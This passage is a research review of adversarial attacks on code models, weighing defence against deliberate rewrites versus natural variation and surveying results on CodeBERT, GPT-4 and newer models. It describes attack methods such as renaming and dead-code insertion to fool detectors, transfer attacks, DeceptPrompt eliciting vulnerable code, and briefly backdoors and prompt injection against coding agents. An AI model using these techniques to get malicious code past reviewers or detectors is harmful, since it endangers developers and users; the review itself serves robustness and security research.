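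Data poisoning and backdoor attacks are different problems from adversarial rewriting, even though a backdoor's trigger can be the same sort of dead code or odd variable name that an adversarial rewrite uses. A poisoner needs access to the training data or the training process, while an adversarial rewrite works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 papers selected by testing method. In metamorphic testing, the tester rewrites a program without changing its behaviour and checks whether the model gives the same answer as before. The tester doesn't have to work out the correct answer, which saves a lot of labour, but a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes the test. The method doesn't require an attacker. The tester can use random rewrites or a search guided by the model's output,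 and the review includes both simple one-pass rewriting and gradient-based searches. Asgari and colleagues also point out that researchers describe this work under several names, including adversarial attacks, counterfactual examples and obfuscation, so a keyword search can easily miss some of it.

Qu and colleagues published a survey of robustness attacks on deep code models in 2024. Asgari and colleagues criticise it for not fully categorising the transformations and for omitting many relevant studies, though they were arguing for a new review at the time. Pan, Ma and colleagues wrote the most recent survey, *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (2026), in Chinese. They organise the field by model architecture and argue that earlier surveys rarely started from the characteristics of code tasks.

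### Classifying attacks by what the attacker has

Yang, Fan and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's knowledge and access. They distinguish between white-box attacks, transfer-based attacks (which search on a substitute model) and query-based attacks (which send candidates to the target model). The paper counts below come from their table, in which one paper appears twice.

| Type of attack | What the attacker can use | Papers |
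|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's internals and training data | 3 |
| Transfer, same dataset | The target's training data, to train a substitute | 1 |
| Transfer, same domain | Data similar to the target's training data | 1 |
| Transfer, cross-domain | A substitute trained on different data, with no knowledge of the target's task | 4 |
| Query, with scores | The target's answers and its confidence in them | 13 |
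| Query, answers only | The target's answers | 1 |

Most of this research assumes that the attacker can see confidence scores. Yet Yang, Fan and colleagues consider cross-domain transfer the most practical kind of attack, because real attackers rarely have the training data, the scores or unlimited queries. Only four of the 22 papers study it. One of these found that rewrites computed on a small sequence-to-sequence model could fool large language models. Wang and colleagues also found strong transfer in code search, but Yefet and colleagues found no significant transfer between older models.

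The simpler division into white-box and black-box doesn't always show what access an attack needs. Chen and colleagues count 33 of their 40 adversarial attacks as black-box, meaning that the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals or its training data. But the 33 include CARROT, which uses gradients and is labeled white-box in their own table, and CODA, which takes its reference programs from the target's training data. Developers therefore have to check the original paper to find out whether an outsider could carry out a particular attack.

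### Kinds of change and the limits on them

The surveys describe three main kinds of change: renaming, inserting dead code and restructuring the code. According to Yang, Fan and colleagues, a successful attack must preserve what the program does, escape the notice of people and automated checks, and use few queries.

Published attacks don't always meet these constraints. Hort and colleagues found transformations that changed the code's behaviour, and Strike can need a great many queries. A rewrite can also be inconspicuous enough to meet the stealth constraint and still be very rare in real code.

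It's also unclear which kind of change does the most damage. Yang, Fan and colleagues cite two studies in writing that code models are most sensitive to structural changes. But in Duan and colleagues' experiments, Strike's success against CodeBERT depended mostly on names. The answer probably depends on the model, the task and how hard the attacker searches within each kind of change, so neither result supports a general ranking.

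### Characters, words and statements

In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) instead classify changes by size, separating changes to characters, to words, and to whole sentences or statements. They also record whether each change affects the code, the comments or the prompt (the request in ordinary language that tells the model what to write). They argue that earlier work neglected prompts.

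Liu and colleagues ran an experiment, not a survey. They asked the CodeGen and InCoder families, GPT-J, CodeLlama and Llama 3 to complete the code in programming problems from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, and judged the models by whether their code worked. They took their changes from two existing toolkits: ReCode, which tests code models, and OpenAttack, which was designed for ordinary language.

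Changes to single words caused the models serious difficulties, while the models were most robust to changes to whole sentences or statements. Results for changes to characters were mixed. Llama 3, a general-purpose model, was more robust in some tests than CodeLlama, a model specialised for code. Models trained on one programming language were also more robust in some settings than models trained on several.

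These results don't settle whether renaming or restructuring does more harm. 62% of the inputs contained only a task description, the import statements and the first line of the function, so there was hardly any code to restructure. The experiment mostly shows how models react when somebody words or types a request differently.

Liu and colleagues illustrate adversarial inputs by comparing the requests "Generate SQL query for selecting records" and "Craft a database query to fetch entries". Two honest users could easily write these, so the label "adversarial" is doubtful. They also cite evidence that less experienced developers write more ambiguous requests, which is natural variation too.

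The hypothetical attacker is either a hacker who has broken into the server that runs the model or an insider who alters prompts before the model sees them. Someone with that much control could often tamper with the model's answer directly instead of looking for a synonym that confuses the model. The experiment is probably more useful as a test of everyday wording, although it doesn't show how often users make these changes.

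### The models and tasks that dominate

Chen and colleagues list the target models and tasks for each of the 40 adversarial attacks they survey. CodeBERT is a target in 15 of the 40. It is more common in the newer work, where it is a target in 11 of the 18 papers in their table for 2023 and 2024. GraphCodeBERT is a target in 11 papers overall and CodeT5 in eight.

Few papers in the review cover models with billions of parameters, far more than CodeBERT has. One tests an attack called DeceptPrompt on CodeLlama, WizardCoder and StarChat, another includes CodeGeeX2, and a third includes a model from the company Replit. DeceptPrompt adds text to a prompt, rather than rewriting code, so that the model writes code that works but contains a security hole.

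Most of the tasks require a model to read code and choose a label. Of the 40 papers, 14 cover vulnerability or defect detection, 13 cover authorship attribution and 10 cover clone detection, with some covering more than one. Only seven papers cover code generation, repair, refinement or translation, which are much closer to what developers now use AI for.

Researchers probably concentrate on a few models and tasks because they need to show that a new attack beats the old ones, and the easiest way is to repeat the old experiments. Even in 2026, Duan and colleagues ran their main tests on CodeBERT and models of similar age. Reusing these models makes attacks easier to compare, but readers learn little about current tools from the results.

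To address this, Asgari and colleagues recommend more tests on code generation and repair, on the types of model that developers use in practice, and on languages such as JavaScript, C#, Go and Rust. They also ask researchers to compare search methods on shared benchmarks and to report the number of queries, the running time and the uncertainty in their results.

The success rates in these surveys are also worth checking against the original papers. Chen and colleagues give DAMP's success rate in targeted attacks as 89%, which was the result for the easiest target label only. They also give MHM's success rates as 46.4% against an LSTM and 54.7% against ASTNN, well below the figures in Zhang and colleagues' paper, and don't explain the difference.

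### Natural variation as a missing comparison

None of these counts shows whether an attack hurts a model more than ordinary differences between programmers do. Yang, Fan and colleagues don't make that comparison in their survey. They come closest when they briefly mention research on how models handle data unlike their training data, but they don't connect it to adversarial attacks.

Chen and colleagues' selection rules make it hard to compare adversarial attacks with natural variation. Their review notes that most researchers treat attacks as a robustness issue, but it classes them as a security issue and includes only papers with an approach to security. A study that measured how a model's accuracy changes as a project evolves, without proposing an attack or a defence, wouldn't qualify. The search terms include "model robustness" but nothing about natural changes in code. The large number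 of attacks in the review therefore isn't evidence that attacks cause more failures than natural variation.

Asgari and colleagues come closer to the concerns of ordinary developers. They worry that a model might miss a vulnerability or fail to repair a bug only because a developer used different variable names or coding conventions. They also mention users with different coding styles or levels of English. These are all natural variation, but the tests they review use transformations that researchers designed, so the results don't show how often users will run into these failures.

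Some of their recommendations would help close this gap. They recommend measuring how natural and readable the transformed code is and how often it compiles. They also recommend testing with rewritten library calls and restructured whole functions, changes that developers make during normal maintenance.

### Attackers and coding agents

The surveys cover what attackers know in more detail than why they would attack. Yang, Fan and colleagues list possible consequences of attacks, such as hiding who wrote a program, getting vulnerable code past a detector or causing a model to generate unsafe code. But they don't consider, for each task, who would benefit from an attack or whether that person could get the same result more easily another way.

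The motive for attacking a model differs a great deal between tasks. A programmer who wants to stay anonymous has an obvious reason to fool an authorship model, and so does one who wants to frame somebody else. It's harder to see who would gain from making a developer's tool write a bad summary of a function. Yet successful attacks on both tasks go into the same count.

This literature largely omits coding agents. None of the 40 adversarial attacks in Chen and colleagues' tables targets one. Yang, Fan and colleagues leave the security of GitHub Copilot and of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini to future work. They expect these systems to bring new risks, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

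A much broader survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), has a long chapter on software engineering agents and a separate section on attacks that subvert them. Its subsection on adversarial code transformations is about a page long and appears under the safety of pre-training. Mahmud and colleagues experimented with rewritten repositories, and Zhu and colleagues with rewrites modelled on real commits. Both studies date from 2026, so of these surveys only the one by Pan and colleagues might be recent enough to include them.

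## The case for fixing failures on natural variation first

The surveys don't compare attacks with natural variation, but some researchers have said which to deal with first. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) want program repair models to cope with the changes programmers commonly make "before tackling less common adversarial attacks and unnatural transformations".

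They mainly object to wasted work. In one of their examples, a rewrite renames the variable `val1` to `b5saeqw1`. If a repair model then fails to fix the bug, engineers could spend weeks on the weakness without helping anybody, because hardly any programmer would choose that name. In their tests, only 52.4% of the inputs that exposed a lack of robustness were natural rewrites. They suggest that developers of compilers and program analysers might also prioritise bugs that natural rewrites expose, since users are more likely to run into them.

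This is a good argument against testing with unnatural rewrites, but some adversarial rewrites are natural. ALERT, for example, picks names that a programmer might well have chosen. Anyone who wants to delay fixing failures on those rewrites too has to argue that attacks are rare or do little harm.

### Roots in computer vision

Le-Cong and colleagues take the idea of fixing failures on natural variation first from *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021), which covers 53 studies of how image models cope with conditions such as rain, blur and sensor noise. Drenkow and colleagues write that accuracy often falls by 30–40% in such conditions. They see a need to "re-prioritize our understanding of model performance on natural data" before working on attacks. They also found that researchers had given attacks far more attention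 than natural conditions. Papers solely about adversarial robustness made up nearly half of the studies they excluded, even though their search terms didn't mention attacks.

Drenkow and colleagues are inconsistent about how serious natural failures are. In their abstract, they call the losses similar in size to those under attack, but in their results they write that most kinds of natural corruption do less damage than adversarial examples. Their case for fixing natural failures first therefore depends mainly on those failures being more frequent.

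Drenkow and colleagues define natural corruptions as rare conditions, such as a snowstorm in a place that seldom gets snow, and claim only that these are more likely than attacks. The claim is easier to defend for code, since names and layout differ from one project to the next. They also criticise the usual image benchmarks for giving every corruption equal weight, although some occur far more often than others and some have worse consequences.

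### The argument in four premises

Neither paper sets out the whole argument step by step. It could run as follows:

1. Every user of a code model encounters natural variation.
2. Most developer tools run on code that belongs to the person using them, who has no reason to fool their own tool.
3. Developers of these tools have limited time and money, so work on attacks takes resources away from ordinary failures.
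4. Guaranteeing that a model withstands every allowed rewrite costs far more than making it reliable on the code it usually receives.

If all four premises hold, developers should fix failures on natural variation first. The premise about ownership is probably the weakest, because a developer's project usually includes packages written by strangers, and many open-source projects accept contributions from people the maintainers have never met.

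### What worst-case robustness costs

There is better support for the premise about cost, though most of it comes from work on images and other numerical inputs. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that worst-case definitions are "too strong" where nobody is trying to fool the model. Such a definition might require the same output for every pair of inputs that lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other. Most real networks would probably fail this test, and checking it is computationally intractable. They propose a probabilistic requirement instead:

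$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\big(\|f(x')-f(x)\| \le k\,\|x'-x\| \;\big|\; \|x'-x\|\le\delta\big)\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of inputs that the model receives in use. The test uses pairs of inputs drawn from $D$ that are within $\delta$ of each other. A pair passes if the model's outputs, such as its confidence in each label, differ by no more than $k$ times the distance between the inputs. The model passes if at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the pairs pass. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, it may fail on at most one pair in a hundred.

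To use this for code, researchers would have to decide when two programs count as close, and they would need to know the distribution $D$. Mangal, Nori and Orso expect $D$ to be unknown in most cases and suggest substituting a standard distribution, but then the result may not reflect the inputs that users supply. They were still implementing their checking algorithm when they published, so the paper offers a definition and a method but no measured savings.

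*PROVEN* (2018) tested image classifiers under random noise. A guarantee that accepted a 0.01% risk of error covered up to 78.9% more noise than a worst-case guarantee on small networks, and up to 32.8% more on large ones.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend worst-case guarantees but acknowledge that they are hard to check. Checking a finished network can take up to five minutes per input, even for a small image model, and the best methods reach a verdict on at most 80% of inputs. The paper recommends designing and training the network so that the check is fast. Ravi Mangal also co-wrote the 2019 paper, and the two are compatible because the 2019 definition is meant only for settings without an attacker.

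Developers can also forgo a guarantee and train a model on rewrites that fool it. This takes fewer resources, but it can make the model worse at its ordinary work. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) adjusted the balance between accuracy under attack and accuracy on unaltered images for two image classifiers, and found that as the first rose, the second fell. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* warns that badly balanced adversarial training can likewise make a model worse at handling real-world code.

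Le-Cong and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a repair model, RepairLLaMA, on extra copies of its training examples with renamed variables. They ranked the renamings by an automatic estimate of naturalness and measured how often the model's fix exactly matched the correct one:

| Renamings added to the training data | Score on original bugs | Score on rewritten bugs |
|---|---|---|
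| None | 73.0% | 27.5% |
| Most natural 20% | 80.3% | 30.3% |
| All | 61.0% | 23.0% |

Adding every renaming to the training set made the model worse even on rewritten code. But the larger set contained more near-copies of the same bugs, and Le-Cong and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to these. The amount of renamed code may matter as much as its naturalness. The researchers also hadn't chosen the renamings to fool the model, so the experiment didn't test adversarial training.

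### Expected harm: a worked example

One way to compare the two problems is by expected harm, which is how often a failure happens multiplied by the damage it does. Suppose a coding tool handles $N$ tasks a year. Let $r$ be the share that fail because of natural variation, $a$ the share that somebody attacks, $s$ the attack success rate, and $d$ the average damage from one failure of each kind. Then

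$$H_{\text{nat}} = N\,r\,d_{\text{nat}} \qquad\qquad H_{\text{adv}} = N\,a\,s\,d_{\text{adv}}$$

Take an invented tool that handles a million tasks. Natural variation makes it fail on 2% of them, and each failure wastes $20 of a developer's time. Attackers target 10 tasks and succeed half the time, and each success costs $10,000 to clean up. Natural variation then does eight times as much harm as attacks, but a tenfold change in any one of several figures reverses the order:

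| Scenario | Harm from natural variation | Harm from attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| 100 attacked tasks instead of 10 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| $100,000 per successful attack instead of $10,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |
| Natural failures on 0.2% of tasks instead of 2% | $40,000 | $50,000 |

With the other figures unchanged, the two harms are equal at 80 attacked tasks a year. The last row shows that fixing natural failures can also change the order.

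Priorities are better based on how much harm a given budget can prevent than on total harm, because developers can't remove all of it. Suppose two projects cost the same. One would prevent a tenth of the harm from natural variation, worth $40,000, and the other would prevent nine tenths of the harm from attacks, worth $45,000. The second is the better investment even with the starting figures. Anyone who argues for fixing natural failures first therefore needs to show that they are reasonably cheap to fix as well as common.

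*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a similar calculation for real image classifiers. One defended model did worse than an undefended model on ordinary images but better under attack. It was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, which implies that it gained about 13 times as much accuracy under attack as it lost on ordinary images. A second defended model was not the best choice at any frequency of attack. These comparisons treat all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake under attack did 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the threshold for the first model would fall to below 0.1%.

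### Random rewrites as a lower bound

Mahmud and colleagues begin without an attacker for a different reason. Their random rewrites give a lower bound on the harm that an attacker with the same rewriting tools could do. The researchers expect such bounds to help developers decide whether to use a coding agent, and which one.

The average is also much cheaper to measure than the worst case. Suppose there is enough money for $R$ runs on rewritten repositories, with $K$ runs on each version. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance in the agent's true success rate between versions, and $\nu$ the average variance that comes from the agent's own randomness. The variance of the estimated average is then

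$$\frac{K\sigma^2+\nu}{R}$$

This is smallest when $K=1$, so Mahmud and colleagues ran the agent once on each of 20 versions of a repository. But one run per version can't reliably identify the worst version, because the agent might have failed by chance. Testing each of the 20 versions 20 times would take 400 runs, and a guided search would need to test many more versions.

The bound applies only to attackers with as much freedom as the random generator, which could alter files throughout the repository. The generator also inserted dead code containing words from the issue description, which could mislead an agent searching for the bug. An attacker who controls a single package might do less harm. Agents sometimes noticed heavy tampering and restored the original code, so Mahmud and colleagues limited how many files could receive this dead code, as an attacker would also have to do.

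A lower bound on the harm from an attack also doesn't help to estimate how often attacks happen. A large drop under random rewrites would be a reason to worry about attackers, but a small drop isn't reassuring, because a guided search might do far more damage. Mahmud and colleagues found average drops of at most 6.7 percentage points. Their reasoning justifies measuring random rewrites first, but not delaying work on attacks.

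### When an attacker chooses the input

Fixing ordinary failures can also provide some protection against attackers. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will get an ordinary input wrong. Many published defences made image models less accurate on ordinary inputs, which made them more vulnerable to this attack. Likewise, if a code review model already misses many ordinary bugs, a malicious contributor may not need a sophisticated search for an adversarial rewrite.

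But how often a failing version occurs naturally is a poor guide to how often an attacker will use it. In a separate passage of the same paper, Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, argues that what matters for security is whether a failure is easy to find, works repeatedly and carries over to other models. A standard attack on images, which takes a single step along the gradient, produces inputs that make up essentially none of the space of possible images, yet most undefended models get them wrong with high probability.

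Repetition can also make the expected-harm calculation badly wrong. Suppose an attacker hides a malicious change in a popular package, and the hypothetical tool checks that package for 1,000 customers. The number of attacked tasks rises from 10 to 1,010, and the expected harm rises from about $50,000 to about $5 million. Nobody could have predicted this increase from last year's rate of attacks. Natural variation doesn't respond to a model's weaknesses this way, because programmers don't choose a coding style for its effect on a model.

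The argument for fixing failures on natural variation first is therefore most convincing for tools such as autocompletion, where an outsider usually gains little from a wrong answer. It is least convincing for tools that decide whether to trust a stranger's code, because attackers are part of their normal use. As Gilmer and colleagues point out, malware authors already disguise their programs to get past detectors.

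### When "later" should begin

Neither Le-Cong and colleagues nor Drenkow and colleagues name a point at which work on attacks should start. Without one, that work could easily never start, since natural failures are unlikely to disappear completely. Reducing natural failures also won't necessarily reduce vulnerability to attacks. Mangal and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are, almost by design, unlike natural inputs, so training on more natural data may not help much.

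Any of the following observations should move adversarial robustness up a developer's list:

- Somebody outside the developer's own tests has used a behaviour-preserving rewrite to fool this tool or a similar one.
- The tool starts to approve or run code from strangers without a person checking it.
- A test with a modest budget finds a rewrite that works repeatedly across projects or models.
- The estimated harm that a defence would prevent exceeds what the same money would prevent by fixing natural failures.

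Waiting for a confirmed attack is risky, because a successful one can look like an ordinary model mistake and go unreported. Defences also take time to build. In the invented example, attacks do as much harm as natural variation when they reach 80 tasks a year. If attacks were growing tenfold each year and a defence took a year to build, the developer would need to start at 8 attacked tasks a year, fewer than the 10 the example begins with.

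## The case for working on adversarial robustness now

There are two reasons to work on adversarial robustness before natural failures are fixed. The first is security. Developers increasingly use models to judge code written by strangers, and some of those strangers will look for a rewrite that gets the verdict they want. The second is diagnosis, which is useful even without an attacker. If a harmless rewrite changes a model's answer, the original answer may have depended on names or layout rather than on what the code does, in which case the model could also fail on ordinary code.

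A reader can accept one argument and reject the other. Yefet and colleagues give mostly security reasons for their work, while Ramakrishnan and colleagues give one reason of each kind.

### The security argument

Yefet and colleagues describe several people who would gain from fooling a code model. A malware author could get a detection model to label a malicious program "benign". A malicious developer in a company or an open-source project could plant a bug that a bug-finding model overlooks. Somebody who wants more users for a library could write code that a search model ranks too highly. In each case the attacker writes the code that the model reads, so they don't need to break into a system. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also use malware detection as their security example. But both teams tested models that name functions or fill in a missing variable, not malware detectors, so their results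 support the security argument only by analogy.

An attacker needs only one version that fails. Ramakrishnan and colleagues build this into the goal of their adversarial training, which is to find the internal numbers $w$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}^k} L(w,q(x),y)\Big]$$

The part in brackets is the $k$-adversary's goal, so each program is scored by its most damaging rewrite. The expectation still averages over programs, though, and a real attacker may be able to choose the program too. Suppose a detector withstands every rewrite of 90% of malicious packages. If an attacker tries ten unrelated packages, there is about a 65% chance ($1-0.9^{10}$) that at least one can be rewritten to get past the detector.

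The same rewrite can work on many programs. Yefet and colleagues found that declaring an unused variable called `introsorter` made code2vec label several different functions, including one that reverses an array, as "sort" with 100% confidence. Such cases were rare, and most of their rewrites worked only on the program they were computed for.

Attacks can also transfer from small models to large ones. *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and other large models on Python functions that another team had rewritten to fool a small model. Each model had to pick the function's name from a list of 500. The attack success rate on GPT-4 was at least 21%. Zhang and colleagues consider this an underestimate, because the full list had about 14,000 names and a shorter list makes the task easier. But the functions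 had no indentation and their names were split into separate words, which was the format the small model needed. A real tool would receive normally formatted code, so the attacks might succeed less often.

GPT-4 is now old, so Wang and colleagues' code search results are better evidence about current models. They tested 20,000 pairs of questions and code snippets. On the small models used to compute the rewrites, the attack raised the similarity score for over 97% of pairs, and the size of each increase correlated strongly with the increase on larger and closed models. An attacker could therefore compare many rewrites on a small model and publish only the most promising, without querying the target model.

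### Whether protection can wait

The security argument also depends on the assumption that protection added after deployment comes too late. This is plausible for code search services, which usually compute and store each snippet's vector in advance. Wang and colleagues point out that a malicious snippet can keep influencing results once it is in the index. A filter for new snippets wouldn't remove it. Similarly, improving a code review model doesn't undo its earlier approvals.

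But some defences work well even when they are added to a model after training. Zhang and colleagues added examples of rewritten code and instructions for reversing the changes to GPT-4's prompt, which reduced the attack's success rate to 14%. When they had a language model write the instructions, the rate fell to 4%. However, the attack was older than both defences, so nobody had searched for rewrites that would get past them.

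Yefet and colleagues had mixed results with defenses added to a finished model. Under their untargeted renaming attack, an undefended code2vec kept its correct answer for only 6% of functions. A filter that hides out-of-place names before the model sees them raised this to 74% and lowered ordinary performance by about 2%. Training the finished model further on attacks raised it only to 14%, whereas full adversarial training reached 69%. The case for acting early is therefore strongest where a wrong answer has lasting effects, and weaker where a developer can add a filter in time and has no earlier errors to undo.

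### The diagnostic argument

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' other reason is usability. A developer who uses a model to explore an unfamiliar project shouldn't get completely different explanations of similar code. In their example, code2seq correctly named a Java function `indexOfTarget`, but predicted `search` after they added statements that print log messages. `search` is a reasonable name for a function that looks for a target, so this change would hardly mislead anyone and matters more as a hint about what the first prediction depended on.

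In *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*, Wang and Wang (2021) deleted statements from Java functions for as long as code2vec or code2seq kept the same prediction. The remaining code averaged about 12 to 19 tokens (names, symbols and other small units of code), or 18% to 24% of the original function, and rarely had more than two statements.

One of the functions, `saveBitmapToFile`, compresses an image and writes it to a file. code2seq still predicted the right name when its input left out the compression call and contained little more than the function's header, a call that closes a file and a log message. When Wang and Wang changed the class name `Bitmap` in the header to `Image`, the prediction changed.

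A person can also recognise a sorting function from two lines, so a model that makes the same prediction from a few remaining lines doesn't necessarily understand code poorly. But the remaining lines were often uninformative, which is more worrying. Wang and Wang could also surround them with unrelated code, often in hundreds of different ways, without changing the prediction. Both models date from around 2019, though, and are far simpler than current ones.

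### Recognising equivalent programs

In *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2024) asked larger models whether two Python functions do the same thing. They made equivalent pairs by renaming variables, adding dead code, swapping operands or converting loops. They made non-equivalent pairs by changing one operator or value, such as `+` to `-`, or by pairing a function with an unrelated one. The test set has 1,860 equivalent and 2,555 non-equivalent pairs.

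The metric was average precision, which is high when a model ranks equivalent pairs above non-equivalent ones. A random ranking would score about 42, because 42% of the pairs are equivalent.

| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B | 70.9 |
| ChrF (compares runs of characters, with no language model) | 55.3 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 50.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 46.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.3 |
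| StarCoder2 7B | 33.9 |

Maveli and colleagues prompted eight language models, and only CodeLlama 13B did better than ChrF. They conclude that the models have little grasp of what code does. CodeLlama 13B's result doesn't fit this conclusion well, and oddly, the larger CodeLlama 34B scored 24 points lower. They used the same style of prompt for every model without tuning it, so some models may have scored badly because the prompt didn't suit them. They also didn't check that the rewritten functions compile, so some pairs may have the wrong label.

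### Predicting a program's output

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 from late 2025. Each model had to predict what a Python program returns for a given input. Most could try again after a wrong answer, up to a limit of five rounds. The table shows the percentage of the 479 programs in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, for which three of the models gave a correct answer:

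| Rewrite | Qwen2.5-Coder | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 97.1% | 100.0% |
| Rename variables | 76.6% | 98.5% | 68.1% |
| Mirror comparisons | 58.5% | 81.0% | 76.0% |
| Swap `if` and `else` branches | 50.7% | 78.3% | 71.4% |
| Convert `for` loops to `while` | 49.1% | 72.4% | 55.3% |
| Move the last rounds of a loop outside it | 18.4% | 29.0% | 29.6% |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best models are fragile, with drops of up to 70 points. The largest drops are probably misleading. In the last row, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score, whether they had started at 33% or 100%. If the rewrite had confused them, the stronger models would probably have kept more. Perhaps only about 30% of the programs had a suitable loop, and the rest counted as failures. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't state alongside these scores how many programs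 each rewrite applied to.

The renaming results are more informative. GPT-5.2 was correct on 98.5% of programs after renaming, so at least that share must have had a renamed version. If Gemini-3 received the same versions, it failed on about 30% of the programs it had solved with the original names. Some of those failures could be timeouts. Others could come from memorisation, since LiveCodeBench appeared in 2024 and Gemini-3 may have trained on its programs. New names could stop a model from recalling a memorised answer.

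Renaming raised the scores of the other eight models. A likely reason is that a program could have two renamed versions, which gave a model extra chances to get it right.

Experts also read the models' explanations and judged that 55% of Llama 3.2's correct answers on the original programs came from flawed reasoning, compared with only 0.2% of GPT-5.2's and Gemini-3's. This is evidence against the idea that the best models mostly guess from surface cues, though a model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

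### Changing the rules instead of the program

In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the programs the same and changed the language. They gave 11 models the formal rules of a small C-like language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. In one version of the rules, familiar operators swapped meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. In another, the operators were symbols from a little-known ancient script, and a model could learn their meaning only from the rules.

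This isn't a test of robustness, because swapping the rules changes the right answer. But it does separate difficulty with new rules from reliance on familiar symbols. On 162 short programs written by people, under one of the two styles of formal rules, the results were:

| Model | Standard rules | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen 32B | 95% | 77% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
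| Gemini-2.5-pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |

DS-Qwen 32B could often follow new rules, but almost never when they contradicted a symbol's usual meaning. Gemini-2.5-pro had hardly any trouble, so not all language models have this weakness. On much longer, computer-generated programs, Gemini's score fell from 69% to 39% with swapped meanings. It also fell to 47% with unfamiliar symbols, so most of the drop with swapped meanings came from applying new rules in a complicated program.

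Maveli, Orvalho, Thimmaiah and colleagues all chose their code changes without feedback from the model. The diagnostic argument is therefore mainly a reason to test models on rewritten code, which needn't be adversarial. A guided search can find weaknesses that random rewrites miss, but after a thousand attempts it may also find a quirk that reveals little about the model's usual behaviour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues report one benefit of adversarial training that doesn't depend on attackers. In a later version of their paper, robust models did better on code from unfamiliar sources, although they weren't clearly better on a different programming language.

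### Names as legitimate evidence

The best objection to the diagnostic argument is that names are more than surface cues, since programmers choose them to tell readers what the code is for. When Yefet and colleagues trained code2vec without variable names, renaming no longer affected it, but its F1 score was about 10% lower on functions that the ordinary model had named correctly. People rely on names too. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2019), who found that shorter identifier names take longer to understand. So a model that gives a wrong answer after a renaming may be reasoning well from misleading evidence.

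This objection is most convincing for function naming, where the "correct" answer is a name a programmer chose. It's much less convincing for predicting a program's output, which doesn't depend on the names of its local variables.

The reply is that a name may inform a judgement but shouldn't override what the code plainly does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, shows how the two should balance. For the sorting function that code2vec labelled "contains", the odds in favour of "sort" are

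$$\frac{P(\text{sort}\mid b,n)}{P(\text{contains}\mid b,n)}=\frac{P(\text{sort})}{P(\text{contains})}\times\frac{P(b\mid\text{sort})}{P(b\mid\text{contains})}\times\frac{P(n\mid b,\text{sort})}{P(n\mid b,\text{contains})}$$

where $b$ is the body of the function without its variable names and $n$ is the names. Suppose the two labels are equally common, the body is 1,000 times likelier in a sorting function, and the name `ttypes` is 50 times likelier in a "contains" function. The odds are then $1\times1{,}000\times\frac{1}{50}=20$ to 1 for "sort", or about 95%. These figures are invented, but code2vec's 99.97% confidence in "contains" would require the name to count for far more than the loops that sort the array.

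A model should give names more weight when the code it can see doesn't show what the program does. If it sees a call to `sanitize(input)` but not the body of `sanitize`, the name may be the best evidence available. But the name is good evidence only if the author is honest, because a malicious author would use it whether or not the function cleans the input. A tool that reviews strangers' code should therefore rely less on names than a tool that helps developers with their own code.

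### Comparing models with people

In one of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's examples, a function puts the number 1 in a set called `arr`, adds numbers until the set has `n` elements, and returns their sum. When `n` is 1, the loop never runs and the answer is 1. SemCoder, a small model trained to reason about code, got this right, but failed after the researchers renamed the set `eAJMfVcq`. The old name gave no information about the answer, so changing it removed no relevant evidence. But nonsense names may make code harder to follow, and a person might make more mistakes too.

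A human baseline would help to separate these explanations. Programmers and models would attempt the same original and rewritten programs, with no programmer seeing two versions of the same one. If $M$ is the model's accuracy and $H$ is the programmers' accuracy, the model's extra sensitivity to the rewrite is

$$(M_{\text{original}}-M_{\text{rewritten}})-(H_{\text{original}}-H_{\text{rewritten}})$$

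Gemini-3's score fell by 32 points after renaming. If programmers' scores fell by 30 points on the same programs, the new names would simply have made the code harder to read. If their scores fell by only 2 points, the model would depend on names far more than people do. Researchers would also need to time the programmers, who may stay accurate by reading more slowly.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's experts graded the models' explanations but didn't attempt the renamed programs themselves. Hofmeister and colleagues' finding that names affect reading time doesn't show how often bad names lead people to wrong answers. Even a full comparison of people and models would settle only whether such failures show shallow reading. A security hole that a tool misses puts the developer at risk whether or not a colleague would have missed it too.

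## Do developers find the rewrites natural?

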